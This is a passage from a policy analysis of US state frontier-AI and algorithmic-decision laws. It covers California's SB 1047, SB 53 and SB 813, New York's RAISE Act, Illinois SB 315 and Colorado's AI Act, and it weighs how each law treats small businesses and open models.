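The bill did not exempt firms for being small. Opponents were correct that it could apply to a small business, such as a laboratory with 40 employees, but only if that business could spend over $100 million on computing for a single model.

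### The opponents' case

In the summer of 2024, a16z warned in an open letter that the bill would chill "the small business entrepreneurship that makes California what it is today" (Fortune, 2024). A later *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill used almost the same sentence. It lists 228 signatories, at least four of them twice. Three of the signatories worked for a16z or its cryptocurrency arm.

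The shared wording suggests that signatories worked from a16z's text, but many added their own reasons. Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of the AI company Nous Research, wrote that the company had begun moving its offices out of California, the kind of relocation the bill's opponents had predicted. He compared the bill to the encryption controls of the 1990s and noted that moving to another state is much easier than moving to another country. Another signatory dismissed AI as "math and statistics".

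a16z (2024) made its detailed case in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, two weeks before the last large set of amendments. It called the $100 million line "largely meaningless" because even young AI start-ups routinely spent more than that on training. Its evidence was that many of them, including several it had funded, had raised well over $100 million. But a company can raise that much without ever spending it on the computing for one model.

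a16z also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, and that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations. Both points misread the bill. The duties fell on developers, and the June draft already limited that word to those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one beyond the threshold. The three models were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4. They had used that many operations in their original training, for which the line was 10^26.

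Some of the letter's other objections were stronger. Company officers would have had to swear, under penalty of perjury, to estimates of very uncertain risks, and a16z expected lawyers to respond by listing every risk they could think of. The firm also objected that competitors could get safety documents through public records requests. The final bill removed the perjury clause and exempted the documents from disclosure. It did not resolve another complaint, that auditors had no accepted standards for AI safety, and left the state to write rules for auditors.

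Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, asked whether the $100 million would include salaries, data and earlier training runs. The bill counted only computing, so it excluded salaries and data, but its treatment of earlier runs was somewhat unclear. He also predicted that the threshold would soon cover many more models, as algorithms improved and computing got cheaper. With the $100 million minimum in place, cheaper computing would instead exempt larger models. If the price halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. More companies would be covered only if more of them spent over $100 million.

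The largest companies made the competitiveness argument. Google said the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", and Meta said it would deter innovation, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The trade association TechNet also opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* called the bill a "disastrous step backwards" that would let other states overtake California.

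Other groups spoke for smaller firms. The venture capital industry's association, NVCA (2024), noted that more than 4,200 AI start-ups in California had raised money since 2020, though very few of them could have afforded to develop a covered model. The Internet for Growth release that quoted the restaurant owner Katy Noochlaor also quoted Russell Lowery, owner of High View Strategies in Sacramento, who said the bill would put "an expensive price tag on the technology".

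Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in an op-ed that the bill would harm academia and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Academics had good reason to care about the bill, since few universities can train large models and many study open ones. Li also had a company, World Labs, which was small compared with firms such as Google but had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024).

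### Start-ups and open models

Opponents had a much better indirect argument, about the free models that small companies build on:

1. Small start-ups can't afford to train large models, so many adapt open ones.
2. A company that publishes a model cannot control what people do with it afterwards.
3. SB 1047 could make that company liable if someone used the model, or a modified copy, to cause a critical harm.
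4. The company might therefore stop publishing its best models.
5. Start-ups would then have to pay for closed models, rely on older open ones or turn to foreign ones.

Few people disputed that small businesses depended on open models. The Markup reported that Llama, Meta's family of open models, had been downloaded more than 300 million times. The founder of a small company called Puma.tech told Newsom that open models were the only way he could compete with large firms. Outside the venture capital industry, Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote that parts of the bill would "directly harm the research, academic, and small business communities" that depend on open-source technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that nearly a third of California's small businesses already used AI to increase their profits.

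The Assembly committee, which backed the bill, gave some support to the second and third steps. It wrote that models' behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. Yet the original developer would remain responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the amount that brought a model under the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety over such a range. Its solution, letting the state change the threshold from 2027, would not help developers before then.

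To support the fourth step, a16z noted that Meta, citing European Union rules, had decided not to release a new version of Llama there. This shows that Meta was willing to withhold a model. But a company can't easily keep a freely downloadable file out of one state, so under SB 1047 it might have had to either publish the model for everyone or not publish it at all.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the six best open models were already Chinese. That had happened without SB 1047, so the bill could at most have sped up the change.

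Calvin replied that the August amendments limited liability to harms that the developer's model had caused or materially enabled. If a criminal could just as easily have built the dangerous model without the original, the original developer was not responsible. The committee had already exempted modified copies outside the developer's control from the shutdown rule. The bill also did not affect open models below its thresholds, and in 2024 all open models were below them. Even the coalition letter from the R Street Institute accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, though it predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier".

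How quickly that would have happened depends on how dangerous the models became. A developer could publish a covered model after testing if the risk was reasonable. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a company that kept it on its own servers could add safeguards, watch for misuse and block users. Anyone who downloaded an open model could remove its safeguards, and the bill required developers to plan for that. So it probably would have allowed some closed releases while forbidding open releases of the same model. Supporters could call that the bill's purpose, but it would still have hurt start-ups. Cautious lawyers might also have advised against publishing models that were safe enough, and no existing model was large enough to show how often that would happen.

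### Wiener's reply and the tally

Wiener mainly replied that the bill applied only to the biggest developers and mostly required what they had already promised. The major laboratories had made voluntary safety-testing commitments to the White House and at international summits, but he told legislators that nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what pressure they would face to make a profit. He also rejected the start-up incubator Y Combinator's claim that developers could go to prison just for failing to foresee misuse. The perjury clause, which he later dropped, punished lying.

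On relocation, he reminded founders that technology companies had also threatened to leave over California's 2018 privacy law, and that this "did not happen". The precedent is useful but limited, because a privacy law that covers companies with Californian customers is harder to escape by moving. a16z claimed that SB 1047 would not apply to developers outside the state, and the final text was unclear on this point.

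The bill proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, to help smaller developers directly, though it depended on funding the legislature had not yet provided. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice thought companies' real worry was liability, which he called "alien to tech".

The bill's supporters included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The blog Astral Codex Ten also listed Elon Musk and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, as supporters. More than 150 organisations and individuals wrote to the legislature to oppose the bill, over three times as many as wrote to support it, according to a Senate analysis that Pluribus News cited. These counts reflect how well each side organised more than public opinion, since a trade association and a single founder each count once. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, said that polls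 showed broad support for AI safety rules and that venture capital firms had mobilised the companies they funded.

The Assembly passed the bill 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. The Senate gave its final approval on 29 August 2024 by a vote of 30 to 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. Opponents had won changes to the text but had not stopped the bill from passing, so it went to Governor Newsom for a decision.

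### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection in the veto message (Newsom, 2024) was that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models", which could give the public a false sense of security. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The message does not mention small businesses, start-ups or open models.

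Newsom's criticism was almost the reverse of the small-business argument. Opponents had said that the bill would reach too many small developers, while Newsom said that it ignored the danger from small models. SB 1047 would have exempted a ten-person company that spent $2 million on a model for designing viruses, and his reasoning suggests that it shouldn't have. The amendments made the bill more open to this criticism. The March draft covered cheaper models if they performed as well as the largest ones, but the dollar threshold, which did the most to protect small developers, excluded them.

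He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He preferred to consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. This approach would spare a large developer whose model was used only for low-risk tasks such as drafting menus, but it would put duties on businesses that use AI to choose tenants or employees, and many of those businesses are small.

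Newsom was partly right about size, since the number of operations used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger. But a rule based on use is hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, because its developer doesn't know how people will use it. The blogger thezvi objected that nobody could enforce restrictions on use once a dangerous system existed. Newsom could have asked for a bill that covered both the largest models and dangerous smaller ones, and he didn't explain in his veto message why a law on large models had to wait for one on small models.

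The competitiveness argument is more visible in Newsom's veto message. He opened by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Earlier that month he had told a technology conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. That is much closer to what the companies had told him than the message's concern about small models. A veto message may leave out some of the reasons for a decision, but this one shows which reasons Newsom was willing to defend publicly, and harm to small businesses wasn't one of them.

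Small-business groups welcomed the result anyway. SBE Council's *California Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) said that "common sense won the day". Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations", according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*. Newsom rejected the view that there was no problem to solve and said that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did not act. He asked a group of experts led by Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, to help design new safeguards. The group's recommendations became the basis of Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

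## Frontier AI laws after the veto: California, New York and Illinois

The working group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group recommended that developers of frontier models disclose how they assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and let outsiders evaluate their models. It illustrated the need for disclosure with the tobacco industry, which had hidden its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

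The group also considered whom such rules should cover. It thought a compute threshold could work as an easy first filter, but it advised against tests based on company size. A small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek had done, and a size test can also cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. California's legislators adopted a revenue test anyway, and New York and Illinois copied it.

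### California's SB 53

An early version of Wiener's new bill, SB 53, covered anyone who had trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to avoid "undue burdens on smaller startups", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for that month's hearing. By 11 September, when the committee published a second analysis, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million.

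The final bill has two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Counting affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the second tier by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no revenue.

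Every frontier developer has to:

- publish a short report with each new model, giving such details as its release date, intended uses and restrictions;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are at risk;
- avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
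- refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers.

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and about every three months it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using its models internally.

SB 53 omits SB 1047's strongest duty, the ban on releasing a dangerous model, and doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down. In July a committee added a requirement for outside audits from 2030. The September version dropped that requirement, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules.

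Under SB 1047, a laboratory that spends $150 million on training would have needed annual audits and could have faced a penalty of up to $15 million for a first harmful violation. If its revenue is $40 million, SB 53 requires little more than the short report and incident reports, and the laboratory is exempt from the penalty clause, which covers only large frontier developers. If its revenue is $600 million, SB 53 requires the full framework, but the maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

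Opponents now disagreed about how the bill treated small firms. One letter quoted in the July analysis said the bill's safety protocols would be a heavy burden for "startups and smaller companies". It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was not in the text before the committee. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, the trade association that had warned about encryption jobs in 1998, complained that the bill did not cover small developers. They cited DeepSeek, Newsom's veto message and the working group's advice, and asked for a test based on a model's risk.

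Their point was sound, because a laboratory with a billion dollars of investment and no product could train the most capable model in the world and face only the lighter duties. But a risk-based test would also have covered some of the small firms that other opponents said they were protecting. The three groups opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, while the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. Some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

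Anthropic supported SB 53, telling legislators that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that the bill avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Those are good reasons for a company to accept a law, but they are also grounds for doubting that the law changed much at first. Anthropic answered that competition could tempt companies to abandon voluntary practices. Newsom signed the bill that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

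### New York's RAISE Act and the start-ups that would close

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was closer to SB 1047. Its sponsors were State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later became a target of industry election spending. In June 2025 the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and venture capital firms including a16z, sent legislators a memo against the RAISE Act and two other AI bills. The memo warned that teachers, students and people who help victims of domestic violence could face legal trouble for using AI. City & State's *'Little tech' lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* reported that the network planned to spend more than six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork.

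The network's campaign page, *Stop the RAISE Act*, said that big companies might manage but early-stage start-ups still refining their models "could be forced to shut down".

The bill's text at the time, as published by the New York State Senate, makes that very unlikely. A "large developer" had to have spent more than $5 million on computing to train at least one frontier model, and over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, or a smaller model trained to imitate one. A start-up that spent $6 million in total on such an imitation would have a frontier model but no duties under the bill, because its spending would be $94 million below the threshold.

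A young company could be covered in two ways. If it bought all the rights to someone else's frontier model, it would take on the seller's duties. If its spending was about to pass $100 million, it had to write a safety protocol before training. A penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation could be serious for such a company, but few people would take "early-stage startups" to mean companies like these.

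The network's page opposed all three bills, and its warning may have suited the other two better. City & State described those as requiring transparency about training data and adding reporting duties for AI developers. But the page had the RAISE Act in its title, and the next complaint on it was about the definition of "critical harm", a term in that act. The sponsors could easily have answered the warning by pointing to the $100 million threshold, but they didn't in the replies that City & State printed. Instead, Bores attacked a16z over a controversial hire, and Gounardes said that the industry's biggest voices had bankrolled Donald Trump's campaign.

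Other opponents had a stronger argument about open models. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, said the bill would effectively block the release of frontier open models in New York because developers would be held responsible for uses they couldn't control. The bill did prohibit releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As with SB 1047, this indirect argument doesn't depend on the bill covering any start-ups.

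The legislature weakened the bill before passing it in June. The version in the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) dropped the annual outside audit and the whistleblower section but kept the ban on unsafe releases. It also narrowed developers' responsibility for what other people did with their models. A developer now had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the harm had to be foreseeable and one the developer could reasonably have prevented. The legislature removed the audit months before the 2026 amendments, although Cooley's comparison attributes the removal to them.

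Opponents then asked Governor Hochul to veto the bill. NetChoice (2025), a trade association, objected to a patchwork of state rules, to holding developers liable instead of criminals, and to disclosures it considered compelled speech. Tech:NYC (2025) said the bill and others would "squander our state's position as a leader in AI". The American Innovators Network kept to the small-business argument, warning in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* of "crushing costs on startups".

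Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She wrote in a memo that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The text she signed still defined covered companies by their spending on computing, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The promised changes became law on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

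The New York State Assembly's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopted California's two tiers and removed the ban on unsafe releases. It cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a 24-hour deadline for those that threaten lives. Large developers must also disclose their major owners and help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

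The American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for amendments that "recognize the unique needs of Little Tech", but said in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that small developers would now have to navigate a growing patchwork of laws. The RAISE Act places no obligations on most of them, because it counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that spends $1 million fine-tuning an open model is therefore exempt, however large the original model was.

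The rewrite could, however, cover more small companies in one respect. The old version required $100 million of spending on computing, while the new one sets no minimum cost for the lower tier. If the price of computing halved, a company could reach 10^26 operations for roughly $50 million and would have to publish the short report and disclose incidents. Those duties are light, and as in California, the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. But New York dropped its spending minimum when it adopted a revenue minimum, and the two protect different companies.

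### Illinois and the return of the audit

Illinois legislators started from the California and New York laws but restored the independent audit requirement that both states had dropped. The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 on 27 May 2026 (Airia, *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework*, 2026), and Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. It makes Illinois the first state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

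The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In California, the main practical objection to requiring audits was a shortage of qualified auditors, and the July 2025 committee had planned to delay the requirement until 2030. Illinois has given the auditing market about eighteen months to develop.

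The Illinois bill's audit requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Supporters emphasised this narrow scope, saying the bill would not bury "every basic chatbot and office tool in paperwork", as Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) put it. Anthropic and OpenAI backed the bill. NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *IL Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Law* (2026) mentioned "some industry opposition" but didn't name the opponents.

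California took a smaller step in 2026. Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, after the Assembly had passed it 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The law requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating organisations that are competent to assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire these organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), so the law adds no duty for frontier developers. A companion law creates a registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. California is therefore helping to build an auditing profession, but the first companies required to hire auditors may be in Illinois.

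### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Frontier developers; main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Main duties | Framework, model reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | Framework, model reports, incident reports in 72 hours, ownership disclosure and a fee | Framework, model reports, incident reports in 72 hours, whistleblower protection, annual audit |
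| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Fines, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Main objections | Revenue test misses risky small developers | Start-ups would close, the state would lose its lead, and open models would disappear | State laws differ |

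The differences among the three laws burden companies less than the word "patchwork" implies. All three states require a report within 24 hours when an incident threatens lives. For other incidents, a company that meets the 72-hour deadline also satisfies California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues call it a patchwork. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a large developer can follow the strictest rule on each point but has to keep checking which rule that is. The White House has asked Congress to override state AI laws, and an override could displace all three.

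### Did the revenue floor win the argument?

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that small developers would have to comply and that start-ups would lose the open models they build on. The $500 million revenue floor largely resolves the first objection. A company below it may still have to file a short report, but that could not plausibly put it out of business.

The $500 million revenue floor does not address the second worry, that start-ups could lose access to open models. Meta, which published the open models that many American start-ups used, has revenue far above the floor, so a ban on risky releases would still have affected it. This worry, the one that mattered most to start-ups, faded because California and New York dropped the ban, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no such ban among Illinois's requirements.

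It's hard to tell which change brought the votes. California raised its size threshold to $500 million in the same weeks that it dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90 percent, and New York made similar changes in a single agreement. A threshold also doesn't stop opponents from making the small-business argument. The RAISE Act already had a $100 million spending threshold when the American Innovators Network warned that start-ups would close.

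Illinois comes closest to a separate test. Its legislators kept the floor, restored the audit requirement and passed the bill with almost no votes against it. OpenAI supported the bill, although it had opposed SB 1047 and its audits. This suggests a floor can make a fairly demanding duty acceptable, as long as the law doesn't forbid releases or threaten penalties in proportion to training costs. But OpenAI may also have wanted a model for a federal law, and by 2026 it was already complying with California's law.

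The floor may change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's technology department must recommend whether the legislature should change the definitions. The legislature could then add a test of what a model can do, as the working group and the California Chamber of Commerce wanted, which would bring some small companies back under the law.

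## Colorado and Connecticut: laws that reach ordinary businesses

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said he would rather regulate AI by how people use it. Colorado had passed a law of that kind, Senate Bill 24-205, four months earlier. It covered both developers, which build AI systems, and deployers, which use them to make decisions about people. A dentist who used AI to hire a receptionist or a landlord who used it to choose a tenant could be a deployer. Opponents of SB 1047 had argued that it would affect restaurants indirectly, but Colorado's law could bind a restaurant directly if it used AI to sort job applications.

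### What the 2024 law required of a small firm

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) classified an AI system as high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about a person's education, job, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required developers and deployers of such systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment or effects based on race, age, disability and similar characteristics.

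Developers also had to document each system's uses, limits, training data and testing for bias, and pass this on to deployers. If they learned that a system had probably discriminated, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers had to:

- run a risk management programme;
- assess each system's impact every year;
- describe their high-risk systems on their websites;
- tell people before a system helped to decide something about them;
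- give anyone who lost out the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal to a human if that was technically feasible;
- report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme, the yearly assessments and the website statement. To qualify, they had to use the system as the developer intended, avoid training it on their own data, and give consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied.

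An accounting firm with 12 employees that bought software to rank job applicants would have been exempt from most of the paperwork. But if 200 people had applied for one job, the firm would have owed the 199 it rejected an explanation and a chance to appeal. That work grows with the number of applicants, so a popular vacancy would have burdened even a small firm. The firm would have lost the exemption if it had trained the software on its own past hiring decisions, as it might naturally want to do.

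Pluribus News reported that Governor Polis complained of "narrow exceptions for small deployers". The exceptions removed few duties but covered many firms, since most American businesses have no employees.

The law did not exempt small developers, so a six-person start-up that sold the ranking software had the same duties as Workday, a large vendor of personnel software that welcomed the law as "a critical first step". The small-business argument was strongest here, because the documents and bias tests cost nearly the same whatever the developer's size. But an exemption would also have had a drawback, because six people can sell software that rejects 100,000 applicants.

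### Signed "with reservations"

Colorado Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez wrote the bill with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, so that the two states would pass identical laws. Then Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto his state's version. Rodriguez went ahead alone, although Polis's administration had urged him to set up a task force instead. The House passed the bill 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024).

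Technology groups asked Polis for a veto, arguing that the bill would harm small businesses that develop AI, Colorado Politics reported. Their objection had merit because the bill did not exempt those businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill could keep small businesses from *using* AI tools, but this objection was weaker because the legislature had already exempted most of those businesses from the costliest duties.

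Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 and attached a letter expressing misgivings about its "complex compliance regime". He told reporters he was comfortable signing because the law would not take effect until February 2026, which left time for changes (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber, told other states that the letter "sounded more like a veto".

A week later, in AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), 16 organisations thanked Polis for his reservations. AFSA represents consumer lenders, and the other signatories included TechNet, CCIA, the Colorado Hospital Association and a local AI interest group. They made both the small-business and the competitiveness arguments, warning of harm to "businesses large and small" and of unacceptable risk for companies thinking of moving to Colorado. They also complained, fairly, that the bill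 had passed in under four weeks and that Coloradans often had to watch Connecticut's amendments to learn what would change in their own bill a week or two later.

In June 2024 Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised to revise the law. They proposed to focus it on developers of high-risk systems rather than on smaller companies that use AI inside software they buy. They also relayed a concern that compliance costs would make it harder for Colorado companies to raise capital.

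### The deal that collapsed

The legislature failed to agree on changes to the law in its regular 2025 session. In August Polis put the law on the agenda of a special session he had called mainly to fix the budget. Members introduced four rival bills, ranging from a rewrite to repeal, and more than 150 lobbyists worked on them, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*.

A deal seemed to be in place on Sunday 24 August. It would have simplified the disclosures, let people correct information about themselves and changed how developers and deployers shared liability (Alamosa Citizen). By Monday morning it was falling apart, mainly over how liable each side should be when its technology discriminated (The Colorado Sun).

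Rodriguez said that consumer groups, educators, labour and business had accepted the compromise but that the technology industry had rejected it overnight. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, replied that the deal "fell short" (Kiowa County Press). The law firm account on LexBlog described "a fractured technology and business lobby", which at least partly supports Rodriguez's version.

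Liability explains the split. If hiring software discriminates, any damages the vendor doesn't pay may fall on the employer who used it, so a small employer gains from the rule that vendors fear most. The technology groups had presented the law as a threat to small business, but small businesses that buy software and the companies that sell it have opposite interests on liability.

Rodriguez gave up and changed his bill to delay the law until 30 June 2026. The House passed it 48 to 14 and the Senate 29 to 3. Nearly all the "no" votes came from Democrats who opposed the delay. They included Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the original law, who accused big technology companies of refusing any liability. Polis signed the delay on 28 August (Greenberg Traurig (2025)).

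### The lawsuit and the rewrite

That autumn Polis set up a working group. Large technology companies, business associations, the ACLU of Colorado and the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition negotiated for six months, according to The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* (2026).

In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued over Colorado's original AI law. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked the law's enforcement while the case continued (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The legislature was considering a scaled-back version by 1 May and passed it on 12 May (Digital Policy Alert). Governor Polis signed it two days later.

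The lawsuit can't have started the rewrite, because negotiations had begun months earlier. It may have hurried the last votes, but it could equally have slowed them, since the order removed much of the pressure of the 30 June deadline. Enforcement was still on hold in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces "high-risk AI" with "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) and covers nearly the same decisions, except those about legal services.

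| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | AI output that helps to make a decision and could alter it | Output that is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome |
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Developer's duties | Documents, including bias testing; public statement; reports to the attorney general | Documents on uses, data and limits; notice of updates; records for three years |
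| Deployer's internal checks | Risk programme, yearly impact assessment and review | Records for three years |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to each person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, correction, appeal to a human if technically feasible | Plain explanation within 30 days, correction, human review if commercially reasonable |
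| Small firms | Deployers under 50 employees exempt from the programme, assessments and website statement | No exemption by size |
| Mistakes | Defence for firms that find and fix them and follow a recognised framework | 60 days to fix most violations, until 2030 |

The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would take less than half of one employee's time. This suggests that few prosecutions were expected.

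### Who got what they asked for

The Colorado Hospital Association had written to the sponsors in 2024, and the new law exempts most health providers and insurers from nearly all its duties, except when they make decisions about jobs. Hospitals must still give an explanation when they use software to decide whether a patient qualifies for financial help. School districts, which had complained that the 2024 law was too burdensome, may now use their existing procedures under federal student-records law. Lenders can rely on the notices that federal law requires them to send to rejected borrowers, if those notices also meet the state's requirements. Holland & Knight (2026) describe such protections as "absent or underdeveloped" in the 2024 law.

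The new law drops the old law's section for small firms. The accounting firm with 12 employees must now keep records for three years. In return it gets some modest relief, since it can post one notice on its careers page, has 30 days to explain a rejection, and usually gets a chance to fix a mistake. The largest savings went to deployers with 50 or more employees, because the legislature abolished the risk programme and the impact assessments for everyone, and most smaller deployers were already exempt.

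The six-person start-up gained much more, because it no longer has to publish a statement, report to the attorney general or describe its testing for bias. Large vendors got the same relief, plus limits on liability. In a discrimination case, a court must divide fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended.

In exchange, deployers got a rule that a contract can't make one side cover damages for the other side's own discrimination. This may be the most useful part of the law for a small deployer, even though it adds a rule rather than an exemption, because a landlord with 20 flats has no power to negotiate a software vendor's standard terms.

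The people who lost most were those who wanted firms to check for discrimination before it happened. At the bill's first hearing, Michelle Daily, a lawyer and veterinarian who had applied for science-writing jobs at 60, said she got no interviews and later learned from a career coach that AI programs were rejecting her. She called the bill "not ideal" but said it would have made a difference in her case. Human review could have helped her, but it starts with one person's complaint, and no deployer now has to check whether its software rejects older applicants as a group.

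The two chambers passed the bill by a combined 91 to 7. Rodriguez called it something "nobody's thrilled with but that everyone can live with". Polis said that replacing the old law would "boost Colorado innovation and entrepreneurship" (710 KNUS's *Colorado governor signs AI, jobs legislation*). He may be right, but both sides had spent two years arguing over forecasts, because the old law never took effect and nobody could observe what it cost or whether it drove anyone away.

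### The rules of October 2026

The legislature left many details to Weiser, who has to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. The draft he published on 11 August extended duties to "midstream" developers (Byte Back (2026)), which stand between the original developer and the final user. Many start-ups that build on large companies' models are probably midstream developers.

The U.S. Chamber made one very good small-business argument against the August draft, which said that the person who reviews a decision must not be a subordinate of the person who made it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, wrote that this would be hard for firms with few staff. If the owner of the accounting firm does the hiring, everyone else there is her subordinate, so she would have to bring in an outsider or argue that review wasn't commercially reasonable. Weiser could solve this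 by adding a sentence that lets small firms' owners reconsider their own decisions on the evidence, though an applicant might not expect much from such a review.

Crenshaw also understated what the law already requires when he wrote that it calls only for a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The statute also requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the software's output and not simply defer to it.

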